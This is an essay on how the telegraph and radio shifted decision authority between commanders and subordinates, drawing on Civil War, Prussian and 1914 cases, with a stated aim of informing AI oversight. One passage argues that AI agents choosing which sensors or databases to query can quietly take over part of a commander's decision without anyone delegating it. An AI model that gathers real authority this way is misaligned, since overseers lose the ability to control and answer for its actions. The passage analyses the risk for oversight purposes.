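# How communication technologies changed military delegation, and what that implies for AI oversight

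## What military delegation is, and why communication matters to it

In military delegation, a commander gives a subordinate the authority to decide certain matters within set limits but stays responsible for the result. The subordinate is usually a more junior officer, but it can be a machine. For instance, the crew of an air-defence battery may set its computer to fire on incoming missiles by itself. Every army delegates, and how much depends partly on communication. A commander who cannot see an event, or cannot get an order there in time, has to leave the decision to whoever is there. Since the mid-nineteenth century, the telegraph, radio, computer networks and live video have each changed what a distant superior can see and order. Armies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), which can sort reports, recommend targets and, in some weapons, choose them.

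Two American generals worked under very different conditions. In November 1864, during the Civil War, William T. Sherman led 62,204 officers and men of the Union army out of Atlanta towards the coast of Georgia. His railway and telegraph links to the rear ended on 12 November. President Lincoln and General Grant knew only the general objective of the march, according to an account hosted by Dickinson College. Lincoln told Sherman's brother that he knew which hole the general had gone in at but not which one he would come out of. No one in Washington heard from Sherman until a scout in a canoe slipped past a Confederate fort to alert the fleet. Sherman himself next contacted his superiors on the night of 13 December, when volunteers rowed him down the Ogeechee River to a navy ship and he wrote to the Secretary of War from on board, according to *The Memoirs of General W. T. Sherman*.

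*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes the other general, a four-star officer who spent two hours at his headquarters watching live video from a Predator drone. He saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound and armed men come and go. He concluded that the compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike, and then chose the size of the bomb.

These stories are an imperfect before-and-after comparison, because the telegraph already existed in 1864 and Sherman marched away from it. Sherman was also the subordinate, whereas the general with the Predator was the superior. But the later general could choose which bomb to use, while Lincoln and Grant could not have chosen Sherman's roads in late November even if they had wanted to.

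### Why commanders delegate

Before about 1800, a commander could usually see the whole battlefield and most of both armies, and the fighting was over in a day. That changed in Napoleon's time, when armies spread beyond one person's view and battles lasted for days, according to *Decentralized Command and Control of High-Tech Forces* (Franz, 2004), a US Naval War College student paper that draws here on the historian Martin van Creveld. Somebody else then had to make the decisions for the parts the commander could not see.

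Franz gives two reasons why this worked. Officers on the spot could see the facts for themselves, and they saved the time it took to send details up the chain and wait for an answer. On Sherman's march, for example, quartermasters needed corn but could not let their wagons lose their place in the column. They rode ahead, found log cribs full of corn, levered up one side and had men inside kick the corn into the wagons. Headquarters would not have thought to order this, and Sherman admitted that his junior officers, left to improvise, often did better than they would have under his orders.

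A superior's attention is also limited. Franz cites a theoretical maximum of five combat actions that one person can manage at once, and a commander stuck on one of them delays the rest. Singer asks who was doing the general's job during the two hours he spent watching the video and doing a junior officer's work. The captains and majors he displaced could not take over the strategic questions he had put aside.

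Delegation also carries three risks. First, the subordinate may make a mistake because he has less information and experience than headquarters. Second, he may want something different from his superior. Sherman's orders let organised parties gather food along the route and forbade soldiers to enter people's houses, yet he conceded that some foragers robbed civilians of jewellery and other goods that never reached the army's stores. He called such acts exceptional, though he had an obvious motive to play them down. Third, a decision that makes sense locally may not fit with what neighbouring units are doing. At Sandersville, Sherman halted the left wing of his army until he heard that the right wing had drawn level. A wing commander who saw an open road ahead might have pressed on and left a gap.

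Commanders contain these risks by setting limits. Sherman gave only corps commanders the power to destroy mills, houses and cotton gins. They were to destroy nothing where the army marched unmolested, but where guerrillas attacked or inhabitants burned bridges, they were to order devastation in proportion to the resistance. In predelegation, a superior grants authority in advance for use under stated conditions, usually loss of contact. Coakley, in *Command and Control for War and Peace*, asks the reader to imagine a command post in which every screen goes blank and every radio falls silent. If earlier plans passed control to the commanders on the scene in that event, something might survive, though any detailed instructions in those plans would soon be out of date.

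### Command, control and intent

*Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999) quotes the US military dictionary's definition of command as the authority vested in an individual to direct, coordinate and control military forces. That individual answers for everything the forces do or fail to do. Control is narrower. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), command sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control modifies those conditions as the situation develops. The term "command and control" (C2) covers the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. Communication matters most to control, because a commander can state an intent once, in a letter, but needs a working link to adjust an operation while it runs.

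Mission command is the style of C2 that depends least on such a link. The superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose how. It comes from the Prussian and German practice of *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics", in which a commander set a clear goal, the resources and a time limit. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces the practice to Prussian reformers, who realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Most Western armies now say they follow it, though they differ a good deal in how far they apply it.

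The method depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when their orders don't cover the situation. In a standard example, Grant instructed Sherman for the spring campaign of 1864 to get into the interior of the enemy's country and damage its war resources, but left him "free to execute it in your own way". Builder and his co-authors argue that if a commander's concept of a battle were sound enough and the subordinates fully understood it, the commander could leave before the fighting began and nothing would be lost. They offer this as an ideal that is rarely if ever met in war. It suggests that heavy message traffic during a battle may be a sign that the plan was wrong or that the people carrying it out had not understood it.

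### Who knows, who may decide, and who does decide

A new communication link directly changes where information goes. It may or may not also change who has the right to decide and who decides in practice. Discussions of command technology often confuse these three things.

The terms for the second and third come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to lie with whoever has the information. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she is poorly informed, any alternative she picks might be worse, so she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal as long as the two want roughly the same things. Overload and urgency make this more likely because they leave her less time to gather information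 herself.

The general in the Predator strike was already accountable for operations under his command and entitled to direct them, so no rule had to change. The video gave him the information he needed to take over, in practice, a decision that normally fell to officers far below him. The reverse can also happen without a change in the rules. A commander may keep the right to approve every strike, yet face so many proposals in an hour that whoever drafts them is in effect making the decision.

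Software can also draft them. A decision-support system gathers data and ranks or recommends options for a person to approve, so formal authority does not move. Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without step-by-step instruction, can take on more. An agent that chooses which sensors or databases to query also determines what information the commander has, and so takes over part of the decision, often without anyone in the organisation deciding to delegate it. Their argument is based on the known properties of such agents, not on trials in headquarters, so it identifies a way authority can move but not how often this happens.

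Centralization means moving decision-making authority up the chain of command, and decentralization means moving it down. Information flowing to the top makes centralization possible but is not itself centralization.

The same distinction appears in the debate over weapons. Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have enough information, time and power over a use of force to be answerable for it. A weapon that needs a person's approval for each action will not act if the person does nothing or the communication link breaks, whereas a weapon that a person can only interrupt will go ahead. States and scholars have not agreed on a fuller definition of meaningful human control, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

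### Why better links could push authority either way

Under the US Army's 1905 field regulations, which its present manual quotes, officers were to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way, or when the writer could not completely foresee the conditions under which others would carry it out. In both cases, the order should stress the objective and leave the means open. Fast communication removes the first reason for avoiding detail but does much less about the second, because a general who can speak to a captain instantly may still not know what is behind the next wall.

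That is why the direction of change is hard to predict. Franz argues against centralizing because a headquarters overloaded with data decides slowly, and he thinks tempo matters more than making the best possible choice. But he concedes that there is a compelling case for it. If headquarters now sees more than anyone in the field and can pass orders without delay, the old reasons for delegating no longer apply, and commanders need not accept the poorer decisions and looser control that come with it. Commanders also know their own intent better than anyone else does. Yet the same network can give a junior officer the wider picture that only headquarters used to have, which removes one of the main objections to letting that officer decide. Singer notes that a 20-year-old corporal can now call in air strikes that a 40-year-old colonel would once have directed.

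Singer, writing in 2009, found generals intervening several levels of command below their own. Enthusiasts for "network-centric warfare", the plan of the late 1990s and 2000s to connect every soldier and sensor, had expected initiative to pass to the lower ranks instead. Singer's evidence is mostly interviews with officers who resented the interference, so it shows that this happened but not how common it was. Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, think digitisation is now moving armies towards decentralised command, because there is too much information for senior commanders to handle.

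People already hold both expectations about AI. One is that AI, networks and surveillance will bring so much data to a single headquarters that an "all-empowered theater commander" can direct the whole fight. An analyst told Breaking Defense (2024) that there was a perfectly coherent argument for this. Matei and Reed set out the other expectation in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025). They expect AI to strengthen mission command at the front by condensing the reports sent up the chain of command and distilling the guidance sent down.

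### The cases and their limits

Eight cases help show which expectation is better. Six are historical: the telegraph in the American Civil War, radio in the two World Wars, computers in air defence, the command of nuclear weapons, the Vietnam War, and the drone wars of the early twenty-first century. Two are current: the American use of the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting and planning tool, in the 2026 war with Iran, and the war in Ukraine, where jamming regularly cuts the kind of links that the other cases depend on. In each case, either a new communication or computing technology changed what a superior could see or order, or an enemy took such a technology away. Enough evidence also survives in each to say something about who made the decisions. The selection is weighted heavily towards the United States, which bought most of this equipment early and has written about it at length.

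The same questions apply to every case: who could decide before the change, who decided after it, what human judgment the change removed or kept, and what the result was.

Eight cases cannot prove that communication technology changed how armies delegated. Builder and his co-authors faced the same difficulty with six battles, which they had picked to illustrate their theory, and they claimed only to be checking whether anything obvious in the history of modern warfare refuted it. The problem is, if anything, worse here. Armies that acquired radio also acquired tanks, and a headquarters with drone video was usually fighting a weak enemy and had two hours to watch. Famous cases are also often famous because something went badly wrong, while cases in which a general watched the screen and left the captain alone are rarely written up. The cases can still refute a general claim. For example, a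 single well-documented case of authority moving down as links improved would refute the claim that better links always centralize command.

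## The telegraph in the US Civil War, with Prussia as a contrast

Popular histories usually credit the telegraph with moving military power upwards. In a typical account, WTOP's *America 250*, a broadcaster's series from March 2026, says that national leaders could now follow a battle almost as it happened, and that generals who had once worked beyond anyone's immediate oversight lost some of their independence. The American Civil War of 1861–65 is a good test of this claim because so many of the dispatches survive. The British and French governments had already pestered their generals with orders by cable in the Crimean War, but the Union built a far larger network than any army had used before.

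### The Military Telegraph Corps

The War Department created the United States Military Telegraph Corps in 1861 and staffed it largely with civilians from railway and telegraph companies. Its top dozen officials held army commissions but kept their jobs managing commercial lines, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Telegraph*. The operators answered to the Secretary of War, not to the generals whose messages they sent. Some operators drank on duty, skipped roll call or took bribes to send private messages ahead of military ones. The generals could also be difficult, and one made an operator work under armed guard because the operator could not reach a nearby office.

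Essential Civil War Curriculum puts the corps at about 1,200 operators and linemen, who built 15,000 miles of line and handled some 6.5 million messages at about 41 cents each. The Civil War Monitor's *In the Line of Duty* gives about 1,500 operators at the peak but only 12,201 miles of land line, plus 147.5 miles of underwater cable and roughly 1,000 miles of temporary field line. The two sources probably counted differently. The corps was large by either count, and it carried more than 4,000 telegrams a day in the middle years of the war.

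When Edwin Stanton became Secretary of War in January 1862, George McClellan, then general-in-chief, had just brought the commercial telegraph lines into his own headquarters. Within weeks Stanton moved them to the War Department, beside his own office. Lincoln had reason to approve. Tilley's *What Lincoln's Telegraph Can Teach Us about Wartime Adaptation* reports that after a Union defeat at Ball's Bluff in October 1861, operators acting on McClellan's orders told the president there was no news, and he learned of the disaster only when he spotted a telegram on McClellan's desk. From 1862 Lincoln read the telegrams himself at the War Department. One operator remembered him saying that he also went there to "escape my persecutors", the people who queued to ask him for favours (*The War Effort*, Mr. Lincoln's White House).

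In the field, the telegraph corps used mules to lay wire, a method Grant described in the chapter *After the Battle* of his memoirs (Standard Ebooks edition). Each reel held about 200 pounds of insulated wire. When the troops halted, a man led a mule along the rear of each brigade while the wire unwound behind it. The crews joined the ends, raised the line on light poles so that wagons would not run over it, and connected a telegraph wagon at every headquarters. They did this without waiting for orders, and it took a few minutes longer than the mule's walk. At Spotsylvania in May 1864, General Hancock telegraphed that he could not hold the ground he had won unless the corps on his right supported him. According to his operator's diary, that corps was in action ten minutes later.

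Since anyone could tap a wire, important messages went in cipher. The Union's main system came from Anson Stager, the corps's superintendent, and NSA's *Civil War Signals* rates it the most effective code of the war. The clerk wrote the words of a message in rows and columns, then copied them out along a prearranged route through the columns. He also swapped important names for code words. For example, an invented nine-word message, "Grant moves tonight toward river with six brigades now", could be written in three rows of three. If the route runs up the third column, down the first and up the second, and the code word for Grant is "Bangor", the operator sends "now with tonight Bangor toward six brigades river moves". Any recipient without the route and the code words, including a Union general, would get nothing useful from the message.

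### Where the wire stopped

Armies used the field telegraph when they had halted. On the march, commanders relied on riders and on signalmen with flags, who climbed hills and tall trees to report what they saw. On the night of 7 May 1864, Grant, who by then commanded every Union army, was riding ahead of his troops with General Meade when they took the right-hand branch at a fork in the road. A staff officer, Colonel Comstock, grew suspicious, galloped ahead alone and returned to report that the road would soon bring them into the path of Lee's army. Earlier that day, Grant had received news by way of Washington about Sherman in Georgia and Butler on the James River.

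Lines were also easy to cut. Guerrillas interrupted one stretch of Grant's link to Washington so often in 1864 that the corps laid 22 miles of underwater cable to bypass it, according to the *Report of Major Thomas T. Eckert*, the official account by the officer in charge of the eastern lines. That July, Confederate raiders cut all the wires joining Washington to the North. For three days, every telegram to Grant had to go to a point on the Maryland coast, then by boat, then by wire again.

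Even when the telegraph worked, the recipient learned only what the sender believed. Charles Dana, an Assistant Secretary of War, sent Stanton eleven telegrams on the first day of the battle of Chickamauga in September 1863. On the second day the Confederates broke the Union line, and Dana fled with part of the army. At four in the afternoon he wired Washington that the battle was a disaster like Bull Run, but General George Thomas was still holding the field with much of the army. Four hours later Dana telegraphed again to admit that his earlier report had been too bleak.

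The battle of the Crater, outside Petersburg in July 1864, had the heaviest telegraph traffic. Meade recalled sending or receiving more than 100 telegrams in five hours, about one every three minutes. He could not see the fighting from his post. By mid-morning he and Ambrose Burnside, the corps commander in charge of the assault, were arguing by telegraph over whether Burnside was telling Meade the truth, while Burnside's men crowded into the crater under fire. The attack failed. Builder et al. suggest that heavy traffic in battle may be a symptom of trouble, and this case fits that suggestion well.

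### Grant's lost reports, March 1862

In February 1862 Grant captured Fort Donelson in Tennessee, the Union's first major victory, and less than three weeks later he lost command of his next expedition. *Grant vs. Halleck* collects the dispatches about his removal. On 3 March Henry Halleck, Grant's superior in St Louis, complained to McClellan in Washington that he had heard nothing from Grant for more than a week. McClellan replied at six that evening that Halleck should not hesitate to arrest Grant if the good of the service required it. The next day Halleck told Grant to hand over the expedition and asked why he had not obeyed orders to report his strength.

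Grant replied on 5 March that he had reported almost daily to Halleck's chief of staff, but Halleck did not get the letter until 9 March. The accusation and the permission to arrest Grant had crossed half the country in about a day, while Grant's defence took four days to travel a much shorter distance. McClellan had a fast link to Halleck and none to Grant, and he judged Grant entirely on Halleck's word. Halleck used his position between them when he told Grant that Washington had advised an arrest, without mentioning that his own accusation had prompted the advice.

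Grant asked Halleck three times to relieve him. An inquiry made on Lincoln's behalf rescued him. On 10 March the army's adjutant-general asked Halleck to state exactly what Grant had done without authority and whether he had made proper reports. Halleck, who now had the unified western command he wanted, recommended dropping the matter. He blamed the missing reports partly on colonels who had failed to report their numbers to Grant and partly on telegraph interruptions.

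In his memoirs, written more than twenty years later, Grant blamed the operator at the end of the advancing wire. The man was a rebel, he wrote, who failed to forward the messages and then deserted to the South with them. The dispatches of March 1862 support Grant's account that communications broke down, but they contain nothing about a rebel operator. They also point to more ordinary causes, such as flooded rivers and letters sent by military post. Halleck's remedy was for Grant to send messengers to the telegraph line at least twice a day.

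### Lincoln's orders to the Shenandoah Valley, May 1862

Two months later Lincoln tried to direct a campaign himself. He had removed McClellan as general-in-chief in March to let him concentrate on attacking Richmond, and had not replaced him. On 23 May Stonewall Jackson's Confederates struck in the Shenandoah Valley, north-west of Richmond, and drove General Banks's small army back towards the Potomac. Lincoln saw that Jackson had gone so far north that two other Union forces might close in behind him.

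On 24 May Lincoln telegraphed John C. Frémont, in the mountains to the west, to move against Jackson at Harrisonburg, and Irvin McDowell, to the east, to start 20,000 men toward the valley at once. McDowell had been about to join McClellan outside Richmond. He obeyed, but called the order "a crushing blow to us" and warned Lincoln that he was too far away to help Banks and that nobody should count on his meeting Frémont in time.

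Frémont did not go to Harrisonburg. He marched north to Moorefield, and on 27 May Lincoln wired to ask what this meant. Frémont replied that his men were weak from hunger, and that since the main object of Lincoln's telegram was to relieve Banks, he had taken the route that would do so. He assumed he had discretion over how to carry out an order, and asked Lincoln to tell him if he wanted literal obedience. Washington told him first to halt and then, on 29 May, to be at Strasburg by noon the next day. Jackson's column passed through Strasburg on 31 May and 1 June, between the two Union forces, and escaped.

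Tilley blames the generals, who he says "faltered" as Lincoln's trap closed. They were certainly slow, but the difference between Lincoln's two orders of 24 May also mattered. He told McDowell that the object was to capture Jackson's force, but he told Frémont, who had to block Jackson's way home, to operate so as to relieve Banks. Frémont had a case that he followed the purpose he was given, although any general explaining a missed order has a strong motive to make such a case. Lincoln was the only man with news from all three forces, and his idea was a good one. But he did not know the roads or how hungry the men were, and his telegrams arrived too late to change a march that had already begun.

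### The sentences Stanton did not read

McClellan, outside Richmond, blamed the government for keeping McDowell's troops from him. He telegraphed Stanton shortly after midnight on 28 June 1862, after losing the battle of Gaines's Mill. In the last two sentences of the message, he said that if he saved his army he would owe no thanks to anyone in Washington, and told Stanton, "You have done your best to sacrifice this army."

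Stanton did not see them, because Edward Sanford, the president of the American Telegraph Company and the War Department's supervisor of telegrams, thought the accusation outrageous and removed it from Stanton's copy. Lincoln, who had read only the shortened version, replied calmly that McClellan should save his army and that reinforcements would come as fast as possible. The full text became public when McClellan published his own report. The account of Sanford's motives comes mainly from David Homer Bates, one of the operators, who wrote it down in 1907.

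By removing those two sentences, Sanford, a businessman outside the chain of command, decided what the Secretary of War would know about the temper of his most important general. Nobody can say whether Lincoln would have dismissed McClellan over them.

### Grant's cipher clerk, January 1864

Generals in the field had a similar problem, because they didn't control the people who handled their messages. Grant fought over this for more than a year. In November 1862, Washington ordered him to arrest John Riggin, an "impostor" posing as a superintendent of telegraphs. Riggin was Grant's aide and was acting on his behalf. The order is preserved in *Series I Volume XVII-II Serial 25* of the *Official Records*, the government's published collection of wartime documents. Three weeks after receiving it, Grant expelled J. C. Van Duzer, one of Stager's men, from his department by the first train. He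 also made the remaining operators choose between obeying him and digging fortifications, as one of them complained in the same volume.

The larger quarrel came in January 1864. Stanton suspected that someone was leaking telegrams, so the War Department prepared a new cipher for messages between Washington and Grant, and entrusted Grant's end of it to one civilian clerk, Samuel Beckwith. When Grant travelled to Knoxville, Beckwith stayed in Nashville, and Grant could not read the dispatches he received from Washington until he returned. In a telegram of 20 January, printed in *Series I Volume XXXII-II Serial 58*, Grant reported that he had ordered Beckwith to share the cipher with Colonel Comstock, and protested that Stager was interfering.

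Stager's defence, in Serial 58, was that staff officers made many errors with ciphers because they did not know telegraphic characters, and that experts were more accurate. Grant wanted somebody always beside him who could read his orders. Both arguments had merit, but Stanton supported Stager. Halleck, now general-in-chief, told Grant that Beckwith had disobeyed Stanton by giving up the cipher and that Stanton had dismissed him. He added that there would be a new cipher, which nobody of any rank could have without Stanton's permission.

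Pfarr (2026) takes the title *He Should Have Gone to Prison* from the best-known line of the affair, which he reads as Halleck saying that the clerk, Beckwith, deserved prison. But in Serial 58 the sentence continues, "if Colonel Comstock had seen fit to put him there." Halleck meant that Beckwith should have let the army lock him up rather than give up the cipher. That rule was harsher, because it required a civilian clerk to defy the commander of all the western armies, in that commander's own headquarters, on the Secretary of War's orders.

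Pfarr also follows Grant's memoirs in saying that Grant gave Beckwith the order before the Knoxville trip and that the clerk cited his War Department instructions to him in person. But in his letter of 4 February 1864, in Serial 58, Grant wrote that he issued the order because of what had happened at Knoxville, and that Beckwith wanted to telegraph Stager first. Grant, who said he knew of no order restricting the cipher, told him to hand it over and inform Stager afterwards. Grant took the blame and praised the clerk as competent and industrious. Beckwith got his job back on 14 February, and Stanton kept control of the cipher.

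### Lincoln, Grant and Sherman in 1864

About five weeks after that letter, Lincoln made Grant general-in-chief. Grant planned for several armies to advance together in May, so that the Confederates could not move troops from one threatened place to another. He travelled with Meade's army in Virginia and left Halleck in Washington to pass messages. The telegraph made this arrangement workable. Sherman, in Tactical Notebook's *Sherman on Signals*, recalled that almost every day Grant knew exactly how things stood with him, across 1,500 miles of wire. Grant also moved his own army with the others in mind. On 7 May he ordered a night march south, partly because he feared that Lee would get back to Richmond first and crush Butler. That afternoon he heard from Washington that Butler had landed safely.

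The telegraph could not make the subordinates better commanders. Within two weeks the Confederates had trapped Butler behind his own defences and beaten Franz Sigel in the Shenandoah Valley, but Sherman and Meade kept advancing.

On 30 April, just before the campaign opened, Lincoln wrote to Grant, "The particulars of your plans I neither know or seek to know." He said he did not wish to impose any restraints and asked only to hear if Grant needed anything. Lincoln knew more than this letter suggests, though writers often quote it as a complete handover. On the same day, his secretary John Hay noted in his diary that the president had talked to him about the plan for a general advance. Lincoln left Grant to decide how to carry out that plan.

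Lincoln also kept reading the telegrams. On 3 August he saw one in which Grant wanted Philip Sheridan to get south of the Confederates in the Shenandoah Valley and follow them to the death. Lincoln wired Grant that this was exactly right, but warned that nobody in Washington intended to do it and that it would not happen unless Grant watched it every day and hour and forced it. Grant left for the valley almost at once. Lincoln had used his access to all the telegraph traffic to order Frémont about in 1862, but this time he used it to tell Grant that the War Department was ignoring Grant's orders.

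Grant treated Sherman much as Lincoln treated Grant. When Sherman proposed to leave John Bell Hood's Confederate army behind and march from Atlanta to the sea, Grant asked by telegram on 1 November whether it would not be better to destroy Hood first. Sherman explained why he could not catch Hood, and on 2 November Grant told him to go on as he proposed. Ten days later Sherman was out of reach. On 11 December Grant could only pass on to Halleck a report from the Richmond newspapers that Sherman had been 25 miles from Savannah on the 7th. The march worked without contact because the two men had already debated the plan by telegraph and because Sherman had left Thomas in Tennessee to deal with Hood.

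### Thomas at Nashville, December 1864

Hood did turn north, and on 2 December his army dug in outside Nashville. Thomas had more men but few horses for his cavalry, and wanted to wait until he found more. Stanton wired Grant that the president was worried, and compared Thomas's caution with McClellan's. Grant, at City Point in Virginia, feared that Hood would slip past Nashville and march for the Ohio River. On 6 December he ordered Thomas to "attack Hood at once" and stop waiting for the horses. Thomas replied that he would, though he thought it hazardous.

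Thomas did not attack. On the 8th Halleck told Grant that Thomas would be relieved if Grant ordered it, but that the responsibility would be Grant's, since as far as Halleck knew nobody in Washington wanted Thomas removed. The next morning Grant asked for the order relieving Thomas. Freezing rain covered the ground at Nashville that day. Thomas reported that he had been nearly ready to attack but now could not, and told Halleck that he would submit "without a murmur" if Grant relieved him. Grant suspended the order.

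On 11 December Grant again demanded that Thomas attack, whatever the weather. Thomas answered that ice covered the countryside and his men could hardly move on level ground. Grant then sent another general, John Logan, westward with authority to take over if Thomas had still not moved, and set out for Nashville himself. On the evening of the 14th Thomas telegraphed that the ice had melted and he would attack in the morning. He wrecked Hood's army in two days. Grant had got as far as Washington when he received a dispatch about Thomas's success from Van Duzer, whom he had put on a train two years earlier. He wired Thomas that he would go no farther.

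Thomas delayed his attack at Nashville first to wait for horses and then, after 9 December, to wait for the ice to melt. The ice is the better-known reason, but Grant found the wait for horses hardest to forgive. The battle supported Thomas's decision to wait for the horses as well, since his cavalry got around Hood's flank and helped to break it. Grant's worry was still reasonable. If Hood had marched for the Ohio, the damage would have spread far beyond Tennessee, and Grant, unlike Thomas, was responsible for the whole war. Fast telegrams did not settle whether Thomas's judgment of the ground at Nashville or Grant's judgment of the wider risk mattered more on a given morning.

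Grant had the formal authority to decide and could reach Thomas within hours. Thomas still in effect chose when to attack, because Grant could not check the ice for himself and, as he told Halleck, was unwilling to do an injustice to an officer with Thomas's record. In Bates's more dramatic account, Eckert held back a final telegram dismissing Thomas until news of the victory arrived. Dispatches from the time confirm the order of 9 December and Logan's journey, but the Eckert story rests on recollections published more than forty years later.

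### Moltke and the Prussian alternative

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff from 1857, also had railways and telegraphs. He drew his ideas partly from studying the war of 1859 in northern Italy, where France and Austria had each struggled to control nearly 200,000 men. According to *The Operational Leadership of Helmuth von Moltke* (Ohls, 1994), a US Naval War College paper, he noticed that subordinate commanders did well when their orders were clear but stopped and waited when orders were missing or contradictory. In his history of that war, Moltke pitied the commander who had to account for his plans every day and hour to a government delegate at his headquarters or to "a telegraph wire at his back".

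His answer was to order less. The instructions he wrote for senior commanders in 1869 advised them to order no more than was absolutely necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be. This approach later became mission command, though the word *Auftragstaktik* came into use only towards the end of the century. The German army carried the practice into both World Wars.

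The Prussian system depended on extensive training. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff*, a short teaching text, describes the selection. About 120 officers a year won places at the war academy by examination, about 40 finished the course, and Moltke took the best 12. They fought imaginary campaigns on paper, rode with him on manoeuvres, and then alternated between his staff and the regiments. The training was meant to ensure that an officer out of touch with headquarters would do roughly what Moltke would have done. The text goes too far in presenting the victory over France in 1870–71 as a triumph of this system over an equal enemy, because the Germans had more men in the field and better artillery.

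The war with Austria in 1866 was the first large test. Moltke used five railway lines to spread three armies along a frontier arc of more than 400 kilometres, and stayed in Berlin, in contact with them by telegraph. On 22 June he wired the commanders to enter Bohemia and seek to unite in the direction of Gitschin, a town about 80 kilometres north-east of Prague. He left the routes and daily marches to them, but on 29 June, when the First Army was dawdling, he telegraphed that the king expected it to speed up and take the pressure off the Second.

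By 2 July Moltke had joined the armies in the field. Late that evening he learned that the Austrians were near the fortress of Königgrätz and that the First Army planned to attack them at dawn. The Second Army, under the Crown Prince, was more than 30 kilometres away. Moltke ordered it to march with its whole strength against the Austrian right flank and to attack as soon as it could. He had no working telegraph line to the Crown Prince's headquarters, so an officer rode through the night and delivered the order at about four in the morning. The order gave the objective and the direction, and the Crown Prince's staff worked out the rest.

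The First Army attacked and struggled all morning. On its left, a single division under Eduard von Fransecky held a wood against parts of two Austrian corps. The Austrian commanders there had left their assigned positions because they saw a chance to turn the Prussian flank, but this exposed their own. In the early afternoon the Crown Prince's troops came through the gap and took the high ground at the centre of the Austrian position. Austria lost over 40,000 men, about half of them prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000. Junior commanders on both sides had acted on their own judgement, but Fransecky did so in support of a plan he understood, while the Austrian commanders disrupted their army's plan.

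In a popular story from the battle, a Prussian divisional commander receives an order from Moltke and remarks that this is all very well, but who is General Moltke? The story may or may not be true, but it fairly reflects his standing, because the king had only begun allowing him to send orders directly to the armies on 2 June.

Initiative also went badly wrong on the Prussian side, mostly in 1870. Karl von Steinmetz, who commanded the First Army against France, marched his troops across the road that Moltke had assigned to the Second. On 6 August one of his divisions attacked the heights at Spicheren, wrongly believing that the French were leaving, and neighbouring units hurried towards the sound of the guns to save it. The Germans won but suffered nearly 5,000 casualties, and they pushed the French back before Moltke could surround them. Ten days later, at Mars-la-Tour, Constantin von Alvensleben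 made what looked at the time like much the same decision. He attacked what he took for a French rearguard and found that it was most of an army, but he held on and blocked the French retreat.

At Gravelotte on 18 August, Steinmetz repeatedly sent his men across a deep ravine into French fire. On the other wing, the Prussian Guard attacked St Privat without waiting for the Saxons coming up on its flank, and lost about 8,000 men. Steinmetz lost his command the following month. But the king had personally approved the last failed assault across the ravine, with Moltke standing nearby. Moltke later wrote that he should not have permitted it. Although the king and Moltke were present, they judged the attack no better than Steinmetz had.

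### Did the telegraph centralize command?

The telegraph did centralize command in some respects. Without it, nobody in Washington could have ordered McDowell to turn around the day after a defeat a hundred kilometres from him, or come within hours of dismissing the commander at Nashville. Stanton's control of the wires, ciphers and clerks was a new kind of central power, and he fought harder for it than Lincoln ever did for control of operations. Grant could also run several campaigns as one, on a scale no earlier American commander had managed.

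The claim fails as a general rule, because Lincoln had much the same telegraph link in 1864 as in 1862 and used it very differently. By 1864 he had found a general he trusted, and the threat to Washington had mostly receded. Part of the evidence that Lincoln commanded by telegraph also comes from a mistake. Tilley writes that Lincoln responded to the stalemate at Petersburg with a new strategy for Sherman, to get into the interior of the enemy's country and damage its war resources. Those words come from Grant's letter to Sherman of 4 April 1864, written two months before the armies reached Petersburg. The letter also left Sherman free to carry out the plan in his own way.

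The comparison with Prussia is limited because Moltke's armies operated closer together, in short wars, under officers he had trained, whereas Lincoln in 1862 had politicians and recently promoted colonels. The Prussian case still shows that a headquarters with a telegraph could choose to send short orders. In the American case, the telegraph may even have made delegation easier. Lincoln could leave Grant alone because he read the dispatches nearly every day and could step in when something was going wrong, as he did on 3 August.

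## Radio in the two World Wars

Lincoln could reach Grant by telegraph only where somebody had laid a wire. Radio removed that limit. Operators began sending Morse code by radio, or wireless telegraphy, in the 1890s, and between the wars armies adopted sets that carried speech. A commander could now reach ships, aircraft and tanks while they moved, all with one message.

A radio signal also reaches anyone else who is listening. An enemy could intercept a message and, if he broke the cipher, read it. Even if he could not read it, he could find the sender by direction-finding, in which two stations some distance apart each measure the direction the signal comes from. The transmitter is where the two lines cross. He could also jam the message by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Interception and direction-finding endanger only those who transmit, because listening sends out no signal.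 An admiral in London could send orders with little risk to his own position, but a ship at sea might reveal its position every time it sent back the reports he needed to give good orders.

Navies adopted radio before armies did. 1914-1918-Online's *Technical Development*, an encyclopedia article by the historian Heidi Tworek, notes that all ninety German warships had it in 1909. Hall explains in *Missed Signals?* that ships had no other way to communicate over long distances, their masts could hold the aerials, their engines supplied the power, and signals travelled better over salt water. Armies already had telegraphs, and early radio sets were heavy and fragile, with signals that were easy to intercept. In August 1914, the Germans intercepted Russian radio messages before and during the battle of Tannenberg.

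### The lieutenant colonel at the Marne, September 1914

While the Germans listened to Russian radio messages in the east, they struggled to communicate with their own armies in France. Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the Helmuth von Moltke who had beaten Austria in 1866, directed the campaign from Luxembourg. By early September the two armies on his right wing, the First under Alexander von Kluck and the Second under Karl von Bülow, were close to Paris. A gap of about 50 kilometres had opened between them, and the British were marching into it.

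In 1914, German supreme headquarters in Luxembourg had a single radio station for all the armies. According to *Communications Telephone*, a short account of German signals that year, each army on the right wing had two incompatible radios, one with a range of 250 to 300 kilometres and the other only 100. The corps below them had no radio and relied on telephone detachments. Even a well-equipped detachment had only 160 kilometres of wire. First Army's headquarters was about 330 kilometres from Luxembourg. Edmonds (1922) says in *The Scapegoat of the Battle of the Marne, 1914* that radio messages took eight or even twelve hours to get through.

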